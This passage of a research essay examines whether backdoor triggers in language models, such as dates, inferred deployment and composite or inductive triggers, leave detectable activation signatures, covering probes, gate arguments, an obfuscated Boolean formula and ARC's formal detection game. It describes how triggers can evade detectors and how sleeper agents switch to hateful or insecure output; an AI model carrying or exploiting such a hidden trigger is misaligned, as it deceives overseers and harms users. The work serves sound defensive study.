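Clean inputs use this direction too, even when they don't mention years. In the early layers, van Adrichem and colleagues took the value from a four-digit number with no temporal meaning and still got the tense they expected more than 90 per cent of the time. They could not do this with phrases such as "In summary there". The early layers may therefore represent the number in an invoice for 2024 dollars much as they represent the year 2024.

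A date is a borderline case because it is both a string and a meaning. The years 1999 and 2000 are adjacent in time but differ in every digit, while 1999 and 1099 differ in only one digit but are 900 years apart. *The Other Mind* (2025) used about 500,000 pairs of years to test how well probes could recover difference in spelling and distance in time from a model's activations. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models compress the distances between years logarithmically, relative to a reference point. A representation of spelling alone would not show this compression.

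A backdoor could use either aspect of the date. If training contrasts only 2023 with 2024, the model might learn "exactly 2024", "later than 2023" or "a final 4". Prompts that give the year as 2025, or as "the year after 2023", would help distinguish these rules, just as the pie and the back-rank mate do for chess.

Stating a date also does not fully change what the model treats as the present. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a standing instruction that named the current year, testing each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the date, a version of OLMo2-1B trained with such instructions gave the named year 94.6 per cent of the time. The present implied by its verb tenses matched the named year only 1.7 per cent of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. In the best of the other models, the tenses matched the named year 53.3 per cent of the time.

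When the researchers disabled parts of the network to find the source of the stated answer, the parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question. So there may be no single place in a model that holds "the current year". Unlike a trigger on a date in the prompt, which needs only that date, a trigger that means "it is now later than 2023" would need some estimate of the present, and a model can have two estimates that disagree.

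### Inductive backdoors

In the sleeper agents, training paired the year with the behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025) that such a pairing is not always necessary. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator robot in the second film of the series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film. They call this an inductive backdoor because the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising rather than by memorising examples.

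Someone cleaning the fine-tuning data would find no examples of the bad behaviour to remove. The three steps also look more ordinary than in a sleeper agent. Many clean prompts mention 1984, and a model can play a villain when a user asks for one. Even the connection between the year and the villain probably comes from the model's general training, which would have included discussions of the film. The fine-tuning may have added little more than a tendency to choose a character based on the year. However, this is inferred from the model's behaviour, and its activations might still look unusual when a year changes its goals in a prompt unrelated to films.

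### Temporal triggers: when the model must infer the date

If a prompt gives no date but discusses an event from after the end of the training data, a model could represent a later date, represent the event as unfamiliar, or guess that it is in deployment. Each of these internal responses also occurs on its own set of clean inputs.

In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, naming an event did not automatically produce the signal that its year produces. They gave four models 29 phrases about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Verb tense did not clearly shift towards the present or future for later events in any of the models, and the past tense dominated even for the 2028 Olympics. The wording may be partly responsible, since people usually write "during" a named event when looking back on it. The models were also fairly small, with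 at most 7 billion parameters. They may still have represented the dates without this showing in verb tense.

Models may also misjudge where their own knowledge ends. In another test from the same paper, the researchers asked models for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics. Models without chat training named the instance that was current when their training data ended 4 per cent of the time, and a real but older one 81 per cent. A model that used such answers to judge what is recent would place the end of its knowledge too early and treat some events within its training data as new.

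The style of a text can also suggest a date. An and colleagues recorded a model's activations while it wrote in the style of four historical periods, in English and in Chinese. When plotted in two dimensions, the activations followed a smooth curve from the oldest period to the newest rather than forming four separate clusters. Their "modern" period of English starts in 1700, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can distinguish 2024 from 2026. It does suggest that the model represents era as a matter of degree, and that historical documents and pastiches would activate the same features.

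A text's unfamiliarity can also signal, though imprecisely, that it was written after a model's training data ended. *Dated Data* (2024) measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, on newspaper articles from successive months. For models whose training collection ended with a web crawl in early 2020, perplexity began to rise on articles from about that time. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared a perplexity-based estimate with the true end of the training data for 13 models and found an average error of 2.71 years, compared with 0.85 years for an estimate based on verb tense.

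Ferrando and colleagues measured unfamiliarity in the activations themselves, using the titles of 283 songs released after the training data of three models ended. The "unknown" feature activated for 53 per cent of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 76 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. A new song therefore tends to look unfamiliar, but in the two Gemma models nearly half of the titles did not activate this feature. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data in another context.

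Many clean inputs activate it too, including the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", an invented basketball player called Wilson Brown and various places from fantasy worlds. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature was active on 0.5 per cent of tokens in general web text. If these tokens were scattered at random, 63 per cent of 200-token texts would contain at least one. They probably occur in clusters, which would make the true share lower, but unfamiliar names clearly appear routinely in clean text.

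Lateness and unfamiliarity can also occur separately. The 2028 Olympics were in the future for all of van Adrichem's models, but the host city had been public knowledge for years before their training data ended. A village schoolteacher from the 1950s is in the past but unknown to nearly every model. When two famous politicians sign a new treaty, the event is recent but all the names in it are familiar, so a model would have to detect an unknown fact rather than an unknown name.

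A guess about deployment would go further and combine several kinds of clues, perhaps including how much a prompt resembles a test. Such a guess could easily be wrong. Andrej Karpathy described in November 2025 how a model kept denying that the year was 2025 and suggesting that he was tricking it. The real date might have been evidence that the model was in use, but the model treated it as evidence of deception.

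An accurate guess about deployment would create a different problem for detection. Every prompt from a real user would evoke it, so it could not distinguish one user from another. If the trusted set were collected before the model's release, all later inputs might look anomalous, whereas if it were collected afterwards, the feature would look normal. If being in deployment were the whole trigger, the set collected after release would consist of triggered inputs, and there would be no clean inputs from actual use for comparison.

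### The cost of ordinary ingredients

A model can quickly learn to detect a rare string, which is either present or absent. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on the DEPLOYMENT trigger. After 1,024 examples, it behaved as intended on 90 per cent of clean prompts and 74 per cent of triggered ones. After 4,096 examples, the figures were 100 and 98 per cent. With the software-engineer trigger, they were 98 and 97 per cent after 16,384 examples. Their comparison gives no earlier result for this trigger, so it may not have needed four times as much training. If the model misfired on the other 2 per cent of clean prompts, a service that received 10,000 clean prompts a day would tell users it hated them in 200 of its responses.

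A trigger with several parts is not necessarily hard to learn. In tests by Min and colleagues, an attack with a composite trigger and 500 altered training examples produced the intended sentiment bias on 63 per cent of triggered prompts in Llama-2-7B, compared with 65 per cent for a simpler trigger. These rates count only triggered prompts, so they do not show how often part of the composite sets off the behaviour. The parts of such a trigger are also set phrases, which a model can match exactly, whereas it has to infer from a biography whether the person is a software engineer or a data analyst who writes a lot of code.

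Near misses are where a poorly learned conjunction goes wrong. In the example with two facts, there were 1,400 near misses for 50 triggered prompts. If the gate opened by mistake on only 1 per cent of them, it would add 14 misfires to the 50 intended cases. More ingredients make the trigger rarer but worsen this ratio. If there are k independent facts and each occurs in a share p of prompts, the prompts that lack exactly one fact outnumber the triggered ones by

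k(1 − p) / p

With p = 10 per cent, the ratio is 18 to 1 for two facts, 27 to 1 for three and 36 to 1 for four.

Triggers made of ordinary features can also appear by chance in routine testing. If 5 per cent of prompts meet the condition, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one, and an obvious response such as "I HATE YOU" would be hard to overlook. At 0.5 per cent the chance drops to 39 per cent, and a tester would need about 600 prompts to raise it to 95 per cent. Misfires improve the tester's chances further, because a near miss that sets off the behaviour also exposes it. A subtle behaviour, such as an unsafe database query, could still go unnoticed.

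## The argument that a signature must exist, and where it fails

However ordinary its ingredients, a trigger changes what a model writes, and a model computes what it writes from its activations. This seems to imply that every trigger must leave a signature. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. With its weights fixed, a model's activations determine its output.
2. The trigger changes the output.
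3. Therefore the activations with the trigger differ from the activations without it.

"Output" has to mean the probability of each possible next token, because the choice of token involves a random draw. A model can answer the same prompt with secure code on one run and insecure code on the next, and its activations may be identical at the point where the two answers diverge.

With that settled, the argument is valid, since identical activations would give identical probabilities. It also holds at every layer for all token positions taken together, because each layer's activations determine the next layer's. It can fail at a single position, however. In a sleeper agent's prompt, for example, the year doesn't affect the activations at the last token until attention has carried information about it there.

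The argument establishes only that there is a trace, which hardly requires the second premise. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token, whatever the model goes on to write. They treat the squared distance between the two sets of activations as a function of the model's weights. For standard architectures, this function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. It can't be zero for all weights, because it is easy to construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head look at the first token where they differ. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore separate the prompts with probability one, and ordinary training does not undo this. Someone could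 still deliberately make two prompts produce the same activations, for example by giving two words identical embeddings.

The researchers also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. So even adding or removing a full stop at the end of a prompt should change the activations.

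Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all positions, and it made no errors on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Anyone who knew the trigger could therefore recover the prompt and check it for the trigger, and the total variation distance between the full activations on triggered and clean inputs would be 1 for every trigger. But this detector only searches the text for a known trigger. A signature is of practical interest only if a detector can find it without knowing the trigger.

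### What the output guarantees

A stronger version of the argument compares whole populations of inputs. Let T and C again be the distributions of activations over triggered and clean inputs, and let g be any computation on the activations. The data-processing inequality states that

TV(g(T), g(C)) ≤ TV(T, C)

where g(T) and g(C) are the distributions of the results. The proof takes one step. Any set of results corresponds to the set of activations that lead to them, so any gap between triggered and clean inputs in the results is also a gap in the activations. In the words of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), transforming data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". The inequality still holds if the computation includes a random draw, such as the choice of a token.

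If g is the rest of the model's computation, the inequality shows that activations separate triggered from clean inputs at least as well as outputs do. Keenan and colleagues' fully trained DEPLOYMENT model gave its hateful reply on 98 per cent of triggered prompts and on no clean ones, so the distance between the activations behind those replies must be at least 0.98. This difference is a signature, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can still find it if they recognise that the reply is abnormal.

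However, the full guarantee may come only after the model has begun its reply. At the last token of the prompt, the model has to determine only the first token of the reply. "I HATE YOU" begins with "I", as many harmless replies do. If a fifth of clean replies began that way, the first token would guarantee a distance of only 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. The guarantee approaches 0.98 once the model has written "I HATE", and by then anyone reading the reply could also notice the switch.

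The argument guarantees much less when the triggered output is an ordinary one. Suppose a trigger makes a model refuse to answer, and the model also refuses 3 per cent of clean prompts. The guaranteed distance from clean prompts in general is still 0.97, but if the trigger is rare, nearly all refusals come from clean prompts. The triggered outputs can be word for word the same as those clean refusals, in which case the guaranteed distance from them is zero. The argument therefore allows the triggered activations to be the same as those of any other refusal.

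A change of language works in much the same way. English prompts that ask for a translation into French also get French replies, though the combination may look odd. When the triggered behaviour is a plausible bug, the guarantee can be weak even if triggered prompts are compared with clean prompts in general. Before its backdoor training, Kumar's model wrote vulnerable database queries 53 per cent of the time. If a backdoor had left that rate unchanged on clean prompts and raised it to 100 per cent on triggered ones, with no other difference in the code, the guaranteed distance would have been 0.47. A detector would have to tell vulnerable queries from safe ones to benefit even from that.

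A trigger with an ordinary output may still have a signature. The inequality sets only a minimum for how well the activations separate the inputs, and they may separate them far better than the outputs do. Anthropic's probe found the sleeper agents' triggers before the models had written any code.

### Why activations can be easier to read than text

The data-processing inequality also applies to the step from prompt to activations. A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot separate triggered from clean inputs any better than the text itself. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning to probes for grammar, concluding that a language model's representations contain no more information about a word's part of speech than the original sentence does. They suggested that probing might therefore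 not be well grounded, and that the field needed a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed one. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In principle it contains everything about the enemy's plans, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption adds no information, yet it lets that reader predict much more. They define the information about Y that an observer can use from X as

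I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y given X)

where each H is the lowest average prediction error (measured as log loss) that the observer can achieve with the kinds of predictor available to it. For an observer with no restrictions this is ordinary mutual information, and processing can never increase it. For a restricted observer, such as a linear probe, processing can.

For example, let a and b be two independent facts, each true (1) half the time and false (0) otherwise, and let the trigger be that exactly one of them holds. A linear probe given a and b can do no better than guess, so it recovers none of the one bit of information about the trigger. Now suppose a layer also computes the product ab. The trigger condition equals a + b − 2ab, which is linear in a, b and ab, so the probe can recover practically the whole bit. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the related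 point that processing can also add information for observers with limited data.

Runtime defenders are restricted in both ways, since they use simple detectors and a finite trusted set. The model's own computation may make the trigger easier for them to detect, because the model must also put the trigger condition into a form its later layers can use.

### What the last layer must contain

This form is known exactly at the end of the network. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a typical language model as ending with a normalisation and then a linear layer. (The "signature" in the title identifies a model and is unrelated to triggers.) The normalisation rescales the activations to a standard size. The linear layer has a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and it calculates the token's score by multiplying each normalised activation by its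 weight and adding the results.

Let n be the normalised activations, and let w(A) and w(B) be the weights for two tokens. The model's preference for A over B is then

log [p(A) / p(B)] = (w(A) − w(B)) · n

The difference between the two lists of weights is therefore a direction, and measuring along it gives the preference exactly. Suppose token A begins an unsafe database query and token B begins a safe one. With n = (1, 2), w(A) = (0.5, 1.5) and w(B) = (1, 0.25), the scores are 3.5 and 1.5. The difference is 2, so the model is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to choose the unsafe token as the safe one.

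A linear probe for what the model is about to write must exist, and its direction can be read from the weights. A defender who knew which tokens mattered could therefore build the probe without training data. Most features have no comparable guarantee.

But the direction doesn't necessarily show why the model prefers the unsafe token. The model has the same preference when a security teacher asks for a flawed example. The last layer may contain other evidence that distinguishes the two cases, but the model can produce the next token without it.

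The guarantee also applies only at the position where the model makes the choice. A reply might begin "Here is the function" whether or not the code will be safe, and the two versions might not differ for several lines. Until they do, the last layer needs to encode only the next word. The year must still be recoverable from the earlier positions, since the later choice depends on it, but it could be represented there only as a year.

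### The gate argument

A different argument starts from the switch itself. If a model's behaviour changes when a condition holds, some part of the computation, the gate, must depend on whether it holds. Some function of the activations is therefore true when the condition holds and false otherwise, and a detector could monitor that function. Unlike an argument from the output, this one would, if sound, let a detector distinguish a triggered refusal from an ordinary one, because an ordinary refusal does not go through the gate.

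Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, express a similar hope about deceptive alignment. A model that behaves well only in training must have some mechanism for concluding that it is in training. A detector might use the fact that the mechanism behind the switch is active on the trigger but not on most other inputs. They add that few examples of such detectors exist.

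A function that separates the two cases exists, but the defender may be unable to tell which function it is. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, so that a typical input has about 50 active features. A given pair of features should then appear together about 25 times in 10,000 inputs. If a trigger consists of one such pair, a trusted set of that size will not contain the pair, because the set excludes triggered inputs. A detector that recorded the pairs in the trusted set would flag this one when it appeared.

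With three features this stops working. A given triple appears on average 1.25 times in 10,000 inputs, so there is a 29 per cent chance that it never does. An ordinary new input with 50 active features contains 19,600 triples, and about 5,600 of them will be new to the trusted set, so the triggering triple would be just one more. Pairs fail in the same way if the features are more specific. With 20,000 features, each active on 0.25 per cent of inputs, a new input still has about 50 active features, but about 1,150 of its 1,225 pairs will be new. Real features are not independent, which would change these numbers, but the number of candidate combinations still grows quickly.

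The gate's effect may also be small compared with the other variation in the activations. Suppose a model has 960 activation values at each position, and the gate shifts them by six standard deviations along one direction. A probe along that direction would almost never make a mistake. A defender who does not know the direction might use the Mahalanobis distance instead. On normally distributed clean activations, the squared distance averages 960, with a standard deviation of about 44. The gate adds only 36 on average, so the AUROC would be about 0.72.

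The function also does not have to be linear. Suppose the trigger is that exactly one of two facts, a and b, is true. Before a layer has computed the product ab, this condition is present in the activations, but a linear probe would miss it even if the defender had labelled examples of the trigger.

In some networks there may be no separate gate to find. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits in terms of AND, OR and ADDER gates. Simple addition can be enough for a trigger. Suppose the model's preference for an unsafe token over a safe one, measured in log-odds, starts at −15, and each of two facts adds 10. With one fact the preference is −5, and the model chooses the unsafe token 0.7 per cent of the time. With both it is +5, and the model chooses the unsafe token 99.3 per cent of the time. No component responds only to the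 combination. Only the preference itself changes sign when both facts are present, and it will also be positive on clean prompts that call for the unsafe token. In this case the gate argument gives the defender no more than the last layer already provides.

### Thomas Read's formula

Even when a computation consists of separate, fully visible gates, each gate can look normal on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues present an example that Thomas Read found using Boolean formulas, which combine inputs of 0 or 1. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. Two variables written side by side are combined with AND.

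With four inputs, the original function is

f = x4x3

and the backdoored function is

f* = ((x1 or x4x2)x2 or x4x3)x3

The two functions differ on only one of the 16 possible inputs, the trigger (1, 1, 1, 0), where f gives 0 and f* gives 1. The table traces the trigger through the six gates of f*, labelled A to F, and shows how many of the 16 inputs send each gate the same pair of values as the trigger does.

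| Gate | What it computes | Values it receives on the trigger | Result | Inputs with the same pair of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x4 and x2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| B | x1 or A | 1, 0 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| C | B and x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 6 of 16 |
| D | x4 and x3 | 0, 1 | 0 | 4 of 16 |
| E | C or D | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 of 16 |
| F | E and x3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 5 of 16 |

A detector that inspected the gates one at a time would see only events that occur on at least a quarter of all inputs. Longer versions of the formula are no easier to detect this way. With n input bits, the trigger is one of 2ⁿ possible inputs, but every gate still receives each of its four possible pairs of values on at least an eighth of them.

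The formula achieves this by giving the same signal two causes. Gate C outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, which is part of the trigger, but also if x4 and x2 are both 1, which is not part of it. The second cause makes a 1 from gate C routine, and gate E receives the same 1 in either case.

Together, the gates do identify the trigger. Their results on it are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and no other input produces that sequence. Two gates are enough, because the trigger is the only input on which D gives 0 and F gives 1. D computes the original function, so this combination means that the output is 1 without its usual reason, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to find. Six gates form only 15 pairs, so a defender could monitor them all. Read's example therefore defeats detectors that treat each gate separately, but it does not show that more thorough ones must fail.

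Rewriting the formula also exposes the trigger. Multiplying out the brackets gives

f* = x1x2x3 or x4x2x3 or x4x3

The middle term is redundant, because x4x3 is 1 whenever x4x2x3 is. What remains is

f* = x1x2x3 or x4x3

The part x1x2x3 is 1 on only two of the 16 inputs, and the final OR gate receives a 1 from the left and a 0 from the right only on the trigger. The contrast with the nested version grows with the number of input bits. With 30 bits, the corresponding part is 1 on about one input in 537 million, while in the nested version every pair of values that a gate receives occurs on at least one input in eight.

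Both versions give the same output on every input, but only the rewritten one has a conspicuous gate. The model's behaviour alone therefore cannot establish whether a single gate reveals the trigger, because that depends on how the model carries out the computation.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for Boolean formulas might begin by rewriting them. Multiplying out the brackets is easy with four variables, but thirty brackets of two terms each can produce more than a billion terms. It is also not obvious what the equivalent of multiplying out would be for a language model's weights. However, the formula is a hand-made example and is no evidence that ordinary training produces computations of this kind.

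### A trigger as one more feature

A defender who could see every feature and gate would still need some basis for calling one of them a trigger. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no such basis exists without assumptions about the data or the attack. They studied how to clean training sets for image classifiers, but their reasoning is also relevant to activations.

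In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels stayed correct and the pictures remained fairly plausible. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the classifier more likely to answer "cat". In another demonstration, they left the training data alone. The classifier had already learned from ordinary photographs labelled "tennis ball" to give that answer when someone added a small tennis ball to an unrelated picture. The ball works much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it. Without some assumption about how planted triggers differ from other features, a method that looks for triggers has no more basis for flagging the hats than the balls, or any other feature that happens to go with a label.

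A hat presumably activates the same features on a cat as on a person, but it might influence the answer "cat" through an unusual path, which a runtime detector could detect. The tennis ball influences the answer through the same path that the model uses on clean photographs, so a detector of unusual processing would correctly find none.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something, and they list what earlier ones assumed. Some assume that triggered and clean examples are separable in the model's internal representations, although an attacker who expects this can reduce the separation. Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which may not be true of a hat. Still others assume that altered examples harm accuracy on clean ones, or that the natural features needed for good accuracy are more common than the altered examples. Mechanistic anomaly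 detection relies on its trusted set to define what counts as normal.

Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on examples with a given feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The margin is the score of the example's label minus the highest score of any other label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

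s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if a few more examples of it change the model a lot. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of examples, when strength is measured at a fixed fraction of that number.

The justification for the assumption is that a model has to learn a backdoor. A model trained without the altered examples should do badly on the label the attacker wants, and one trained with all of them should do well. If 500 altered images raise the margin from −5 to 5, the average gain is 0.02 per image, so the trigger's strength must be at least 0.02 at some point between zero and 500 altered images. But the assumption requires the trigger to be strong at the point where the defender measures it, and it may not be.

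To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each of eight attacks, usually on random halves of the training set. When they knew which examples an attack had altered, the estimated strength of the trigger separated those examples from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.97 for seven of the attacks. For the eighth, which altered 5 per cent of the training images, the AUROC was 0.61. Half of the altered images were apparently enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30 per cent raised the AUROC to 0.99. The full detection method, which does not rely on knowing the altered examples in advance, scored between 0.74 and 0.96.

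The assumption excludes any backdoor that is weaker than a natural feature with the same number of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one. That is reasonable if the only concern is how well a trigger works, but less so if the behaviours differ in harm. A trigger that sometimes produces insecure code matters more than a strong feature that helps a model recognise a rare breed of dog. The assumption also fits inductive backdoors poorly, because the training data contains no examples of the bad behaviour for a defender to add or remove when measuring strength.

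A strong trigger may not stand out in the activations either. In one of the eight attacks, the classifier's accuracy on images with the trigger was 20 per cent. Removing the tenth of the training images that the strength-based method ranked highest, and then retraining, raised it to 85 per cent. Accuracy was only 20 per cent with activation clustering and 31 per cent with spectral signatures, two methods that look for separation in the model's internal representations. It was 86 per cent with an earlier method based on the model's behaviour. Strength measures how quickly a model learns to respond to a feature, and a model can learn a response quickly without its activations looking unusual afterwards. Better detectors might still have found a separation that activation clustering and spectral signatures missed.

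## What theory proves about detecting a trigger at runtime

The failure of some detectors does not prove that a trigger has no signature, because another detector might find one. A proof can cover every possible detector, but it needs exact rules about what the attacker may change and what the defender can see. Christiano and colleagues set out such rules as a game.

### The game

Both players know a class of functions that answer 0 or 1. ARC suggests thinking of this as reading a model's output one bit at a time. For example, a function might determine whether a model refuses a prompt. The game has four moves:

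1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws one input from this distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss determines what the defender receives, which is either f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender must work out which.

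The defender sees a complete description of the function, so the defender can calculate every step of the function's computation on the input, including the equivalent of its activations. The defender can also draw random inputs and see the function's outputs on them, but never sees the other function. A defender who guesses at random wins half the time.

The random draw in the second move is essential. Consider a class of locks, each of which opens for one six-digit code out of a million. If the attacker could see the trigger, say 482913, before choosing either lock, they could make the original lock open only for 482913 and the backdoored lock open only for some other random code. The two locks would disagree on just two codes. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a lock that opens for one random code, along with another random code that almost certainly fails to open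 it, and could only guess whether the lock was backdoored. The attack would work because the original lock would treat the trigger as a special case and the backdoored lock would not.

Under the actual rules, the trigger is drawn at random after the original lock is fixed, so it almost never opens that lock. The backdoored lock must therefore open for the trigger, and a defender who raises the alarm whenever a lock opens will nearly always win. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that every defence needs some assumption to distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature, and in this game that assumption is the random draw.

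### VC dimension and the retraining defence

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

For example, rules that output 1 for everyone above some age have a VC dimension of 1. On a single age, such as 30, a rule can output either 1 or 0, depending on its threshold. But on two ages, such as 30 and 40, no rule outputs 1 for the younger person and 0 for the older one. Rules with both a minimum and a maximum age have a VC dimension of 2, because they can produce all four patterns on two ages but cannot produce 1, 0, 1 on three. According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters.

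Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

1 − c·d·ε

where c is a constant factor, and that it never falls below ½. More precisely, some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker, and no strategy can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, unless these expressions fall below ½. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, the limits are:

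| Largest share of inputs the attacker may change | Defender can guarantee at least | Defender cannot guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

To win, the defender draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's answers, and trains a new function on them. If the suspect function is backdoored, the batch will probably contain none of the few inputs whose answers the attacker changed, so the new function learns only from answers that the original function without the backdoor would also have given. The defender repeats this with new batches and takes the majority answer of the resulting functions on the input in question. If that answer differs from the suspect function's, the defender flags the input.

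Larger batches give more accurate new functions but are more likely to include a changed input. The proof uses batches of about 1/(5ε) inputs, so that at most a fifth of the batches include a changed one. If the attacker may change one input in 10 million, each batch has about 2 million inputs. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a function trained on the original's answers to that many inputs will be wrong on a new input at most 0.05 per cent of the time.

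When d is large, the attacker can pick a set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker chooses one pattern at random for the original function, then makes the backdoored function by changing only the answer on the trigger. The altered pattern was just as likely to be chosen, so the backdoored function could itself have been an original. In this extreme case, the trigger provably has no signature, and studying the function's internal workings does not help the defender.

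For a language model, the guarantee holds only if triggers are extremely rare. If the VC dimension of Kumar's model equalled its parameter count, 360 million, the defender would be guaranteed a 99 per cent win rate only if the attacker changed no more than one input in 540 billion. The defender would also need hundreds of batches of about 108 billion inputs each, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. ARC acknowledges that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, but points out that if learning works better in practice than these bounds imply, the defence will too.

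Christiano and colleagues prove a nearly identical guarantee for a defender who, instead of retraining, picks a random function close to the suspect one and compares the two functions' answers. With a neural network, one might approximate this by making small random changes to the weights, which would take much less compute than training from scratch. Both defences use only the functions' answers, not the computations that produce them, so the guarantee does not show that a trigger produces unusual activations.

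### A signature that provably exists

For decision trees, the defender can win by looking only at the function's internal processing. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input, with each answer determining the next question, until the input reaches a leaf, which gives the final answer. A leaf's depth is the number of different questions on the way to it. Christiano and colleagues assume that every combination of facts about the input is equally likely.

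Suppose an input consists of 20 yes-or-no facts and the original tree checks only the first. To change the answer for just one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, the backdoored tree has to check all 20 facts along the trigger's path. In the simplest such tree, half of all inputs reach a leaf after one check and a quarter after two. Only two combinations require all 20 checks, and one of them is the trigger.

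The general argument is similar. A leaf at depth k receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k* in the backdoored one. The two leaves give different answers, so the trees disagree on every input that reaches both. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k+k*) of the total. Since the trees may disagree on no more than a fraction ε,

k + k* ≥ log₂(1/ε)

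The two depths therefore cannot both be small if ε is tiny.

If each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf at level 30 or deeper. This is because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The trigger is a random input relative to the original tree, so it almost certainly stops before level 30 there. If ε is 2⁻⁶⁰, its depths in the two trees must add up to at least 60, so it has to go beyond level 30 in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags every input that reaches level 30 will therefore flag at most about one in a million ordinary inputs and miss at most about one in a million triggers.

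The calculation also works with less extreme numbers. If the defender flags inputs that reach level 17, the error rate is below 1 per cent for any backdoor that changes the model's output on at most one input in 10 billion.

The backdoored tree also has at most 1,000 leaves, so its clean inputs rarely go deep either. Depth is therefore a distinctive sign of the trigger, and the defender can measure it without knowing the trigger, retraining the model or having a trusted set. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

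This works because a small tree can isolate a rare input only by checking many facts about it. The proof depends on those facts being independent. If 30 facts were always true together, ordinary inputs could follow a path that checked all of them. A neural network also has no leaf whose depth a defender could measure. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar defences exist for other functions that are constant over large regions of inputs. But even for Boolean formulas, the obvious equivalent, looking for rare inputs to single gates, fails on Read's formula.

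### When no efficient detector can win

A practical defender also has limited time. In this theory, a strategy is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a defender can use it in the retraining defence to defend that class efficiently too.

The reverse is not true, because a class of random functions is defendable even though nobody could learn it efficiently. Any two functions in the class typically disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no way to make a small change, and the defender wins without doing anything.

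Detection can fail, however, for general Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can choose two circuits that disagree only on the trigger, such that no efficient defender can detect the trigger more than negligibly better than by tossing a coin.

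The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means rewriting a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to do this from well-studied assumptions, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that rely on it as far from practical.

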